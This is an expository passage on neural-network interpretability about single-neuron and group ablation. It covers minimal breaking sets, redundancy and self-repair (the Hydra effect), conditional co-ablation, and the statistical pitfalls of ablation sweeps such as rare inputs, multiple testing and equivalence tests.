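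The model's answer changed as the set of ablated neurons shrank. At 30 of the reductions, with between roughly 5,400 and 2,016 neurons ablated, the model called itself Bard, the name Google used for its chatbot before Gemini. The test treats "Bard" and "Large Language Model" as the same result because neither contains "Gemma". Ablating the final 680 neurons therefore stops the model from saying "Gemma", but other ablations can do the same and produce a different answer.

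### What the 680 neurons are

The algorithm guarantees only that its result is 1-minimal, which means that the behaviour comes back if any one neuron is taken out of the set. A smaller breaking set could exist inside the 680, because removing two or more neurons at once may still leave a set that breaks the behaviour. Zeller makes this point for the general case in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. A smaller set could also exist elsewhere in the layer. A search that relies on such tests alone would have to try essentially every subset to be sure of finding the smallest one, and 6,144 neurons have $2^{6144}$ subsets, a number with 1,850 digits.

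The search can miss a smaller set of neurons. Suppose twelve neurons support an answer. Two strong ones, A and B, contribute 5 logits each, ten weak ones contribute 1 each, and the behaviour breaks once 10 logits are gone. Ablating A and B is therefore enough. If the list begins with A and ends with B, the first half contains A and five weak neurons, which together contribute 10 logits, so the search keeps that half and discards B. Restoring any of these six neurons would bring the behaviour back, so the search stops at six instead of two. If A and B are next to each other at the end of the list, the same algorithm finds the pair.

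DEJAN searched the neurons in the order the model file lists them and did not repeat the search in a shuffled order. The order probably mattered, because the 680 neurons fall into 104 unbroken runs, one of them 60 neurons long, whereas 680 neurons chosen at random from 6,144 would form about 605 runs. Neighbouring neurons in an MLP block have no special relationship, since rearranging them all need not change what the network computes. But the search discards neurons in consecutive slices, so it also leaves consecutive slices behind. DEJAN acknowledges this and suggests rerunning the search in a shuffled order to test it.

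The search drops any neuron it can do without, however much that neuron contributes to the intact model, so 680 is not a count of the neurons involved in the answer either. In the example with twelve neurons, all twelve contribute, but the search returns six or two of them. If a hundred equal neurons supported the name and losing 60 were enough to remove it, the search would return 60.

1-minimality does give a lower bound in a weak sense. For each of the 680 neurons, the model still outputs the name when the other 679 are zeroed, but not when that neuron is zeroed too. Each neuron therefore contributes on this prompt. But the search stops where the name is only just lost, so even a very small effect can decide the answer. A neuron may be in the set because it carries information about the name, or because zeroing it slightly increases a disturbance that was already almost large enough to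 remove the name. Setting the 680 neurons to their mean activations instead of zero, and rephrasing the prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

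## Can a few neurons matter together when none matters alone?

Two neurons are enough to give a clean sweep of a behaviour that depends entirely on them. Suppose a network's score for the right answer is the larger of two activations,

$$M = \max(a, b),$$

and on some input both are 5. With $a$ at zero the score is still 5, because $b$ supplies it, and the same is true the other way round. The sweep therefore records a cost of zero for each neuron, the same as for a neuron that isn't connected to anything. Ablating both in the same forward pass takes the score from 5 to 0.

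### Interactions

The interaction of two neurons is their joint cost minus the sum of their single costs:

$$I_{ij} = C(\{i,j\}) - c_i - c_j .$$

It is zero when the costs are additive. A positive interaction means that the single costs understate what the two neurons do together, usually because each can cover for the other. A negative one means that the single costs overlap, as when a behaviour needs both neurons and losing either is already enough to break it. With $a = b = 5$:

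| Score | Cost of ablating $a$ | Cost of ablating $b$ | Joint cost | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| $\max(a, b)$ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

The two activations don't have to be equal. If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 4, zeroing $a$ alone lowers the maximum by 1, zeroing $b$ alone doesn't change it, and zeroing both still lowers it by 5. With a threshold of 2, neither neuron would count as critical.

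Testing pairs can fail in the same way as testing single neurons. If the score is the maximum of three activations, all equal to 5, then every single ablation and every pair costs nothing, and only the loss of all three does any damage. For larger sets, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the standard generalisation

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, C(A),$$

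which is the part of the joint cost of $T$ that no smaller subset accounts for. For three neurons, it is the cost of the triple, minus the costs of the three pairs, plus the three single costs. In the example this gives 5.

### The six neurons behind "an"

The group of six Llama-3.1-8B neurons that favours words beginning with a vowel after "an" behaves much like this. Shilov and colleagues did not set out to find this group. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to estimate every neuron's effect on the prediction and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then searched for neurons that repeatedly appeared together.

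They then took 100 random prompts on which the group had passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency. In the six layers containing the group, they zeroed every MLP neuron at the last token position except the six members and four "always on" neurons. The "always on" neurons rank among the most important on a large share of prompts. In this reduced network they ablated each of the 64 subsets of the six and measured the mean KL divergence from the intact model. In the table, L14:11888 is neuron 11888 of layer 14.

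| Members left active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| All except those two and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| L14:11888 alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

L14:11888 alone produces most of the group's effect, yet removing only it from the full group raises the KL divergence by at most about 0.01. Removing only L5:3846 also raises it by at most about 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.59, so their interaction is at least 0.57. The KL divergence somewhat exaggerates interactions because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If two neurons had equal and additive effects on the logits, removing both would raise the divergence by about twice the sum of their separate increases. Here the joint increase is about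 30 times the sum, which the squaring alone is unlikely to explain.

The position of L14:11888 also rules out one explanation of the redundancy, that the other five members compensate when it is ablated. They are in layers 2 to 13, so ablating a neuron in layer 14 can't change their activations. Either their usual output was already enough, or some layer after 14 makes up the difference. Shilov and colleagues call the arrangement "redundant voting", with votes of unequal weight.

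The joint effect also appears in the full network. When Shilov and colleagues ablated only the six members on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median KL divergence was 4.99. Ablating six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. Ablating the group had little effect on some prompts, such as "to give you an", where the common phrase is enough to suggest "example". The neurons were ablated one at a time only in the reduced network, though one would expect the individual effects to be no larger with thousands of other neurons restored.

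Other groups are less robust, such as the name-copying group mentioned earlier, which fails when it loses one of its seven neurons. So a small group that is necessary as a whole may or may not have a critical member, and the experimenter has to ablate the members separately to find out.

### Sets that collapse a whole model

Ablating the vowel group spoils one narrow behaviour. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, looked for small sets whose loss ruins a language model altogether. Their method has two stages:

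1. Run the model on one short text, add random noise to the input vectors 100 times, and rank the activations by how much they change on average.
2. Zero the top-ranked activation, then the top two, then the top three, and continue until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

Qin and colleagues ran the search on 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and it stopped after 3 to 45 of what they call neurons. In 18 of the models, perplexity on Wikipedia text then exceeded 1,000. Three models, each with about 70 billion parameters, scored zero on all seven benchmarks they tried.

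The second stage ablates items cumulatively from the top of the list, so it can't show that each member of a set is harmless alone. If the model collapses when the third item is added to the first two, the third alone might have been enough. For two Llama models, Qin and colleagues settled this by masking every subset of the four items they had found. The table gives the most harmful subset of each size, with the rise in loss calculated from the perplexities.

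| Masked | Llama-3.2-1B: perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| One | 18.5 | 0.03 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Two | 19.7 | 0.09 | 14.2 | 0.05 |
| Three | 24.9 | 0.33 | 30.2 | 0.81 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.39 | 386,563 | 10.26 |

In the smaller model, the effects of ablating each of the four neurons alone add up to 0.09 nats, while ablating them together has an effect of 11.39 nats. Testing every pair and triple as well would not have come close to predicting the collapse, since the four-way interaction $I_T$ is 10.6 nats. This is the clearest measured case of a joint effect that ablating fewer neurons does not reveal. The evidence covers two models, and in the other 19 some members of the set may be critical alone or may not be needed.

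But these four items are probably not neurons in the usual sense. Qin and colleagues report that four neurons make up 6.43 parts in 100 million of the smaller model's total, which implies about 62 million neurons, but the model has only 131,072 MLP neurons. The paper defines a neuron only as an activation with a layer and an index, and it masks values at several sites, including the outputs of the gate and up matrices, the down-projection and the attention blocks. Counting all of those sites would still give well under a million.

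Most of the critical items are in the down-projection. If the mask applies to the output of that matrix, which is the natural reading, each of these items is one coordinate of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. All 8,192 hidden neurons in the layer contribute to that coordinate, so masking it removes a small part of each neuron's contribution to the residual stream. The result would then concern four coordinates of the residual stream, which a sweep of MLP neurons would not have tested.

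The damage is also general, and it resembles the loss of a super weight, which is in the same matrix. Qin and colleagues multiplied the critical values in Llama-3.3-70B by different factors. Perplexity rose from 5.5 to 6.1 when they halved the values, to 26 when they reversed the signs, and to 3.9 million when they zeroed them. The network's performance therefore seems to depend more on the values being large than on the information they carry.

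The individual loss increases in the table are large for a sweep, though tiny next to the collapse. When Qin and colleagues masked ten random outputs of the up matrix in the smaller model, which has the same effect as ablating ten random MLP neurons, the loss rose by about 0.0001 nats. Ablating any one of the four critical items alone raises the loss by at least 100 times that amount. An experimenter who looked only for increases above a high threshold would have found nothing, but one who read the sorted list of increases might have noticed all four.

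Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, came closer to ablating hidden neurons. They studied models that describe images, and masked values in the gate branch of the MLP blocks. The gate function in these models maps zero to zero, so masking a neuron's gate value also zeroes its activation. Masking five neurons collapsed LLaVA-1.5-7b on all ten kinds of object they tested, so that it produced only end-of-text markers. Collapsing a second model, InstructBLIP, required masking between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons.

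Lu and colleagues also worked down a ranked list, so the fifth neuron might have been enough alone. Their counts are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of neurons whose removal breaks a model. InstructBLIP's language component is derived from Llama-7B, which collapsed when a single weight was zeroed, so InstructBLIP's true minimum may be far below 1,200.

### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

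With plain redundancy, the spare neurons do the same thing whether or not the others are present. In self-repair, a later component behaves differently because an earlier one is missing, and this offsets part of the damage within the same forward pass. A network could compute the maximum of two non-negative activations in this way:

$$\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a).$$

The first neuron feeds the output directly, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$. When $a$ and $b$ are both 5, the later neuron outputs 0. If the experimenter ablates $a$, the later neuron receives 5 and outputs 5, so the score doesn't change. The later neuron applies the same weights to a different input, so no learning has taken place. A sweep would measure a score change of zero for each of the three neurons.

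In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues described this behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They studied whole layers, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and the total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts, not with zeros.

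On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect, and the two were only weakly related. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disturb the layers that read from it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and measured the direct effects of all the others again. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more than before. They named this effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when it loses one, though they note that the later layers only partly make up for the loss. Some late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less when the ablated layer was no longer raising it.

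The same comparison is possible for a single neuron. If a neuron directly adds 3 to a logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 1, the rest of the network's contribution has risen by 2 in response. McGrath and colleagues didn't test this for neurons, and removing a whole attention layer is a much bigger change for later layers to react to than removing one neuron.

### Conditional co-ablation

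A backup that wakes up only after a failure is invisible to a sweep, because the sweep ablates it while the main component is still working. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures each component twice, once with the main components present and once without them. The steps are:

1. Choose a primary set $S$, the components that seem to do the job in the intact network.
2. Run the network intact, and run it again with $S$ ablated.
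3. For each candidate $u$ outside $S$, run the network with only $u$ ablated, and again with $S$ and $u$ both ablated.
4. Compute the change in the logits that ablating $u$ causes in each condition. With $z$ for the logits, these are $z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}$ with $S$ present and $z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$ with $S$ removed.
5. Turn each change into a single number, the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over the prompts.
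6. Subtract the first number from the second, and rank the candidates with the largest growth first.

In the example with the maximum, suppose $a$ is the primary set. Ablating $b$ has an effect of 0 while $a$ is present and 5 after $a$ has been ablated. Ablating an unconnected neuron has an effect of 0 in both cases. Gong and colleagues prove that the second measurement is sometimes necessary. They construct cases in which a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network, so no score computed from those three quantities can distinguish them.

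They also prove that the change in $u$'s effect on the logits equals the sum of all the interactions between $u$ and the members of $S$. For a primary set of two components, $s$ and $t$, that is

$$I_{\{u,s\}} + I_{\{u,t\}} + I_{\{u,s,t\}} .$$

The experimenter gets the total without having to measure the terms.

The method needs two shared runs and two more for each candidate. Gong and colleagues applied it to attention heads in GPT-2-small, on sentences that the model completes with one of two names. Earlier work had identified three "name-mover" heads that supply the correct name, along with eight backup heads. Taking the three primary heads as $S$ leaves 141 candidates, so the method takes 284 runs over the prompts.

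This network compensates well for the loss of its primary heads. Ablating all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the primary heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, for which guessing gives 0.5:

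| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head with the primary heads removed | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

Some heads are important whether or not the primary heads are working, as the third row shows. Subtracting the intact effect keeps these heads from displacing the backups.

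Two controls support the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that did about as much damage when removed as the primary set. When they used the 16 best matches as $S$, the average score fell to 0.40, so the method isn't just picking out heads that react to any damage. They also ablated the primary heads while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that these couldn't respond. This lowered performance by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads, although the random figure varied a lot.

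Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the ranking with a direct measure of repair in 12 further tests. The two agreed better than chance in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, the method's choices completed a partial circuit better than random choices. They beat a stronger control, the next most likely heads of the same type, on five of the eight.

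The method can be applied to MLP neurons as well as attention heads. For the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B, it would take about 479,000 passes per prompt, twice as many as an ordinary sweep, though an experimenter who has already run the sweep needs only the second half. Choosing $S$ is harder. Gong and colleagues started with a circuit that other researchers had already mapped, but a sweep that finds no critical neuron leaves no obvious primary set. The neurons whose ablation does the most damage are a reasonable first choice when some of the damage is clearly above the noise. If ablating each neuron alone does no damage, as for $\max(a, b)$ with equal activations, the sweep gives no basis for choosing $S$.

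### Spare copies from dropout

Training with dropout may also make networks redundant. Dropout zeroes a random fraction of the neurons at every training step, so the network has to work without them. Morcos and colleagues argued that this reduces a network's dependence on any few neurons only up to a point. A network that memorises its training examples can withstand dropout by copying the information in one neuron to several others, but dropout creates no pressure to make more copies than are needed at the fraction used in training.

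Suppose a network stores each memorised label in three interchangeable neurons, any one of which is enough to produce it. Dropout of 10% would remove all three only one time in a thousand. Dropout of 30% would remove all three 2.7% of the time, and the network would need six copies to bring failures below one in a thousand. Ablating one neuron at a time would reveal no critical neuron in either the three-copy or the six-copy network. But ablating a random half of the neurons in the three-copy network would erase about one label in eight, and ablating 80% would erase about half.

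Morcos and colleagues tested their idea with cumulative ablation. They zeroed more and more units in random order and plotted accuracy against the number ablated, averaging over several random orders. Such a curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. They measured accuracy on the training examples because some of their networks had learned randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised.

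They trained small networks to label handwritten digits with dropout of 10%, 20% or 30%, some on the true labels and some on shuffled ones. All of them lost little accuracy until the fraction of neurons ablated reached the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail. Those trained on true labels stayed much more accurate, and their dropout fraction made little difference.

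The drop occurs where the copying argument predicts. This is still indirect evidence, since Morcos and colleagues didn't look for the copies themselves, and other kinds of redundancy could produce a similar curve. Dropout also isn't necessary for a network to survive ablations, because McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it.

Cumulative ablation curves distinguish networks that a single-neuron sweep might not. Even without dropout, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on true ones. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 image classifiers on the same correctly labelled data, and the five that did best on new images withstood cumulative ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust throughout the curve, not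 just up to some fraction of neurons removed. However, a curve averaged over random orders shows how much damage removing a typical group does, so it can easily miss a particular pair that matters only when both neurons are removed.

### Why nobody tests every pair

The obvious way to find neurons that matter only together is to ablate every pair, then every triple, and so on. A network with $N$ neurons has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. The MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B form 28.7 billion pairs, so testing every pair on 100 prompts would take 2.9 trillion forward passes, compared with 24 million for the single-neuron sweep.

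For Llama 3.2 1B, on the same consumer graphics card as before, the times for a single prompt are:

| Ablated together | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131,072 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 8.6 billion | 30 years |
| 3 | 375 trillion | 1.3 million years |
| 4 | 12 quintillion | 44 billion years |

With faster hardware and large batches, a well-funded group could test all the pairs, but not all the sets of four. $N$ neurons have $2^N$ subsets, which is why Qin and colleagues went down a ranked list instead of testing every subset. Exhaustive tests are practical only for small groups that another method has already picked out. Six neurons have 64 subsets and nine have 512, but 30 have more than a billion.

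Ablating random groups tests many pairs in one run, but any particular pair rarely comes up. If each run ablates a random 1% of the neurons, both members of a given pair are in the group about once in 10,000 runs, and all members of a given set of four about once in 100 million. Larger groups would include these combinations more often, but ablating more neurons also does more damage. When Qin and colleagues masked 1,000 random outputs of the up matrix in Llama-3.2-1B, less than 1% of its MLP neurons, average perplexity rose from 18 to 113, and the result varied enormously from one random choice to the next. Damage that large and variable would make an interaction between two neurons hard to see.

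An adaptive search such as ddmin avoids testing most subsets but may miss the smallest set. Testing pairs from a shortlist takes even less computation, since 100 candidates have only 4,950 pairs. But the shortlist has to contain the right neurons, and selecting by single-neuron ablation effects or gradients can leave them out. When $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 4, their maximum doesn't change if $b$ moves slightly or drops to zero, so $b$'s gradient and ablation effect are both zero, and neither would put it on the shortlist.

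## What does a cost below the threshold show about a neuron?

A cost below the threshold shows only that ablating this neuron alone, on these inputs, did less than a stated amount of damage on a stated measure. The neuron may still be useful. Its ablation cost can be zero if the rest of the network makes up for its loss. Even without such backup, its cost can fall below the threshold because of the measure, the choice of inputs or chance.

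### Damage that the measure misses

The damage in the Colosseum and three-neuron examples didn't lower accuracy, because the right answer kept its lead. That lead can shrink a lot without changing accuracy. If the right answer leads by 4 logits and ablating one neuron cuts the lead to 1, the model still answers correctly, but also ablating a second neuron with the same effect would put a wrong answer ahead.

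Comparing generated text has the same weakness. If a model always picks its most probable token, its text stays the same until a different token becomes the most probable at some position. If an ablation cut the probability of "Gemma" from 0.99 to 0.51, the answer would stay the same, though the loss on that token would rise by 0.66 nats. The Gemma 4 sweep compared only text, so it could not have detected such a change.

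Accuracy becomes more sensitive with more prompts, because some of them will have narrow leads. If the leads are spread evenly between 0 and 10 logits, reducing each by 0.1 logits flips about one answer in a hundred. A set of 200 prompts would show about two flipped answers, but a set of 20 would show no change about four times out of five. A logit difference would show the loss of 0.1 on every prompt.

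### Averages and rare inputs

As with the Sudoku neurons, a neuron that matters only on rare inputs can have a low average cost. Suppose ablating a neuron has a cost of 5 nats on one input in 1,000 and zero on the rest. The average cost is 0.005 nats, which is below a threshold of 0.01. A random sample of 100 inputs would contain none of the rare inputs about 90% of the time, and the measured cost would then be zero.

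Averaging over different kinds of input causes the same problem, and in 2018 it led to a dispute about image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues had asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class of image are the ones a network needs most. For each unit, they compared its average activation on the class that activates it most, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

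$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} .$$

A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only on cats scores 1. Morcos and colleagues then ablated each unit and recorded the change in loss over the whole test set.

A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much ablating it would harm the network. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them to understand networks may be misleading.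 They measured selectivity only for classes and left open whether the result holds for other features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the overall measure was the problem. They trained classifiers on ImageNet (1,000 object classes) and Places (365 scene classes). They then ablated one unit (a whole feature map) at a time and recorded the drop in accuracy for each class.

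One unit in the fifth layer of a Places network responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Ablating another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A 50-point drop on one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points if accuracy on the other classes doesn't change. In the three layers Zhou and colleagues plotted, no single-unit ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half of the units in the fifth layer, ablating the unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

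The worst of many class drops will usually be positive even when an ablation does no systematic harm. Suppose an ablation flips 4% of the answers at random, half of them from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Places has 200 test images per class, so the drop on any one class has a standard error (the typical error from testing a limited sample) of 1.4 points. The largest of 365 such drops will be about 4 points. For ImageNet, with 50 test images in each of 1,000 classes, it will be about 9 points. Drops of 23 or 50 points are far larger than these, but a drop of 10 points on one ImageNet class would be little evidence of systematic harm. As a control, Zhou and colleagues ablated random combinations of units instead of single units, and the worst class drops were smaller.

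Both sets of measurements held up, but each side gave up part of its interpretation. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity doesn't predict the overall cost, but reported that it predicts the worst class drop well, with ablation of more selective units doing more damage. Barrett and colleagues, a group that included Morcos, accepted that some selective units are critical for single classes. But they noted that many selective units were unimportant and that the size of the correlation was only about 0.22. A rank correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranks.

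Unit attributes are more useful for predicting which class an ablation will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from selectivity, using the units of three networks. It was right for 38% of the units in two other networks, compared with 0.3% for choosing one of the 365 classes at random.

Given this dispute, a low overall cost is weak evidence that a unit is dispensable. An experimenter running a sweep can guard against this mistake by recording the cost for each kind of input as well as the average. Because the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be an overestimate, the experimenter can use half of the prompts to find the kind of input with the highest cost, then measure its cost on the other half.

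### Small costs that add up

Zhou and colleagues also ablated units cumulatively, choosing at each step the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

The wider the layer, the more the total can exceed the single costs. Suppose a layer has 6,144 neurons, each with an ablation cost of 0.001 nats, well below a threshold of 0.01. If the costs are additive, ablating the whole layer costs 6.1 nats, which would reduce a right answer's probability from 90% to about 0.2%. To guarantee that the whole layer costs less than 0.1 nats, the threshold would have to be 0.000016. Even that threshold works only if the costs are additive, and they were far from additive for the four items that Qin and colleagues masked together.

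The effect of ablating a neuron is also more likely to fall below a fixed threshold in a larger network. If 600 neurons contribute equally to a 6-nat reduction in loss, ablating any one of them raises the loss by 0.01 nats. If 6,000 neurons share the same contribution, ablating one raises it by 0.001. A sweep with a threshold of 0.005 nats would find 600 critical neurons in the first network and none in the second, although both networks depend on the layer to the same extent.

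### No failures in a limited number of prompts

Suppose ablating a neuron breaks the behaviour on a fraction $p$ of all prompts. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

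If an ablation causes no failures in 100 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. For 1,000 prompts, it is about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this $3/n$ rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication, for any $n$ above 30. For a single prompt, the exact bound is 95%. The Gemma 4 sweep used one prompt, so it gives almost no information about how often any of those ablations would change the answer to other prompts.

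*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for clinical trials. It advises readers who see a report of zero events to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for events. Both questions also apply to a sweep. If its measure registers only a changed answer, it will miss other effects even with a thousand prompts.

The bound extends to a whole sweep, with one complication. If no ablation of any neuron fails on any of the $n$ prompts, then $3/n$ is an upper bound for all the neurons at once. This is because a neuron with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through without a failure, and the sweep could not have been clean unless it did. But suppose some neurons do fail, and the experimenter wants a bound for all the others. If thousands of neurons have a failure rate of $3/n$, about 5% of them will show no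 failures by luck. For $N$ neurons the bound is then

$$p \approx \frac{\ln N + 3}{n} ,$$

which for 6,144 neurons is $11.7/n$. With 100 prompts, this means a failure rate of up to about 11% for a neuron that never failed.

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent, and prompts written from a few templates are not. Suppose a set of 1,000 prompts consists of 100 questions, each phrased in ten ways, and that results for two phrasings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The set is then worth only about

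$$\frac{1000}{1 + (10 - 1)\times 0.5} \approx 182$$

independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1.6%. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when a test samples the same item repeatedly. A factor of three is equivalent to losing eight ninths of the sample. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with the problem by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it calculates the uncertainty.

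### Comparing each prompt with itself

Average costs also have sampling error, and its size depends heavily on how the experimenter calculates the cost. The loss varies widely between prompts because some are much harder than others. Suppose its standard deviation across prompts is 2 nats, while the effect of ablating a neuron has a standard deviation of only 0.05 nats. If the experimenter tests the intact network on 100 prompts and the ablated one on 100 different prompts, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.28 nats. The experimenter could not detect a true cost of 0.02 nats this way.

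A paired comparison, which runs both networks on the same 100 prompts and averages the differences, reduces the standard error to $0.05/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.005 nats, so the cost of 0.02 is four standard errors above zero. The sweep already runs every prompt with and without each neuron, so the experimenter only needs to keep the separate differences $c_i(x)$ and calculate the standard error from their standard deviation.

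*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for comparing two different models on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. At about 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of 11 percentage points, and a paired one can detect a difference of 8. Combining pairing with averaging over several answers to each problem lowers the detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points. Wang expects larger gains when the two models are more alike, and a network with one neuron ablated differs from the original only in that neuron.

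Averaging several answers helps because a model that samples its answers can get the same problem right one time and wrong the next. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this noise, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing so where possible. The remaining uncertainty comes from having tested these prompts and not others.

The standard error doesn't account for rare inputs that are missing from the sample. For the neuron that matters on one input in 1,000, a sample that misses those inputs gives an average cost of 0 and a standard error of 0. The $3/n$ rule is more useful. If 1,000 prompts show no large cost, up to 0.3% of all prompts might still have one. At 5 nats each, those prompts would add 0.015 nats to the average, enough to put the neuron above a threshold of 0.01.

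### Thousands of tests at once

Suppose all 6,144 neurons in a layer have a true average cost of zero, and each measured cost has a standard error of 0.005 nats. About 140 of the measured costs will exceed a threshold of 0.01 nats by chance, and the largest will be around 0.019. If the experimenter instead tests whether each neuron's cost is significantly above zero at the usual 5% level, about 307 neurons will pass.

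The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each neuron's p-value must then be no higher than 0.05/6,144, or about 0.000008, which requires a cost of at least 4.3 standard errors. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/N$, the second with $0.05/(N-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

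This protection is useful when the experimenter wants to announce a critical neuron, but it also makes it easier to conclude that there are none. For example, the neuron discussed earlier has a true cost of 0.02 nats, four standard errors above zero. Its cost would be significant 99% of the time if tested alone at the 5% level, but only 38% of the time after correction for 6,144 tests. An experimenter who applied the correction would therefore probably miss it.

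An experimenter can use the first sweep only to pick candidates, such as the 50 neurons with the highest measured costs, and then ablate each of them on fresh prompts. The correction for multiple testing covers 50 tests instead of 6,144, and the new estimates don't have the upward bias that comes from picking the largest of many noisy numbers.

### Showing that a neuron is harmless

A cost that isn't significantly above zero may be small, or the experiment may have been too noisy to measure it. To show that a cost is small, the experimenter needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the cost is at least as large as some margin, rather than zero. The experimenter rejects this assumption if the 95% upper limit for the cost, which is the average plus 1.645 standard errors, is below the margin.

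The following four neurons show how the two tests can disagree. The margin is 0.01 nats.

| Neuron | Average cost | Standard error | Significantly above zero? | Upper limit | Shown to be below 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | no | 0.020 | no |
| B | 0.001 | 0.002 | no | 0.004 | yes |
| C | 0.004 | 0.001 | yes | 0.006 | yes |
| D | 0.020 | 0.003 | yes | 0.025 | no |

Ablating A or B has no significant effect, but of the two, only B has been shown to have a small cost. A and C have the same average cost, but only C passes the equivalence test, even though ablating it does measurable harm. A sweep that reported only significance would group A with B, although A's cost could still be above the margin.

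The experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the costs, because afterwards they could always choose one just above the largest upper limit. The margin should also relate to the size of loss that matters for the behaviour. If the behaviour breaks after a loss of 4 logits, a margin of 0.4 logits would let the experimenter conclude that no single ablation causes a tenth of that loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines equivalence tests with paired comparisons and a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears when there is no true effect.

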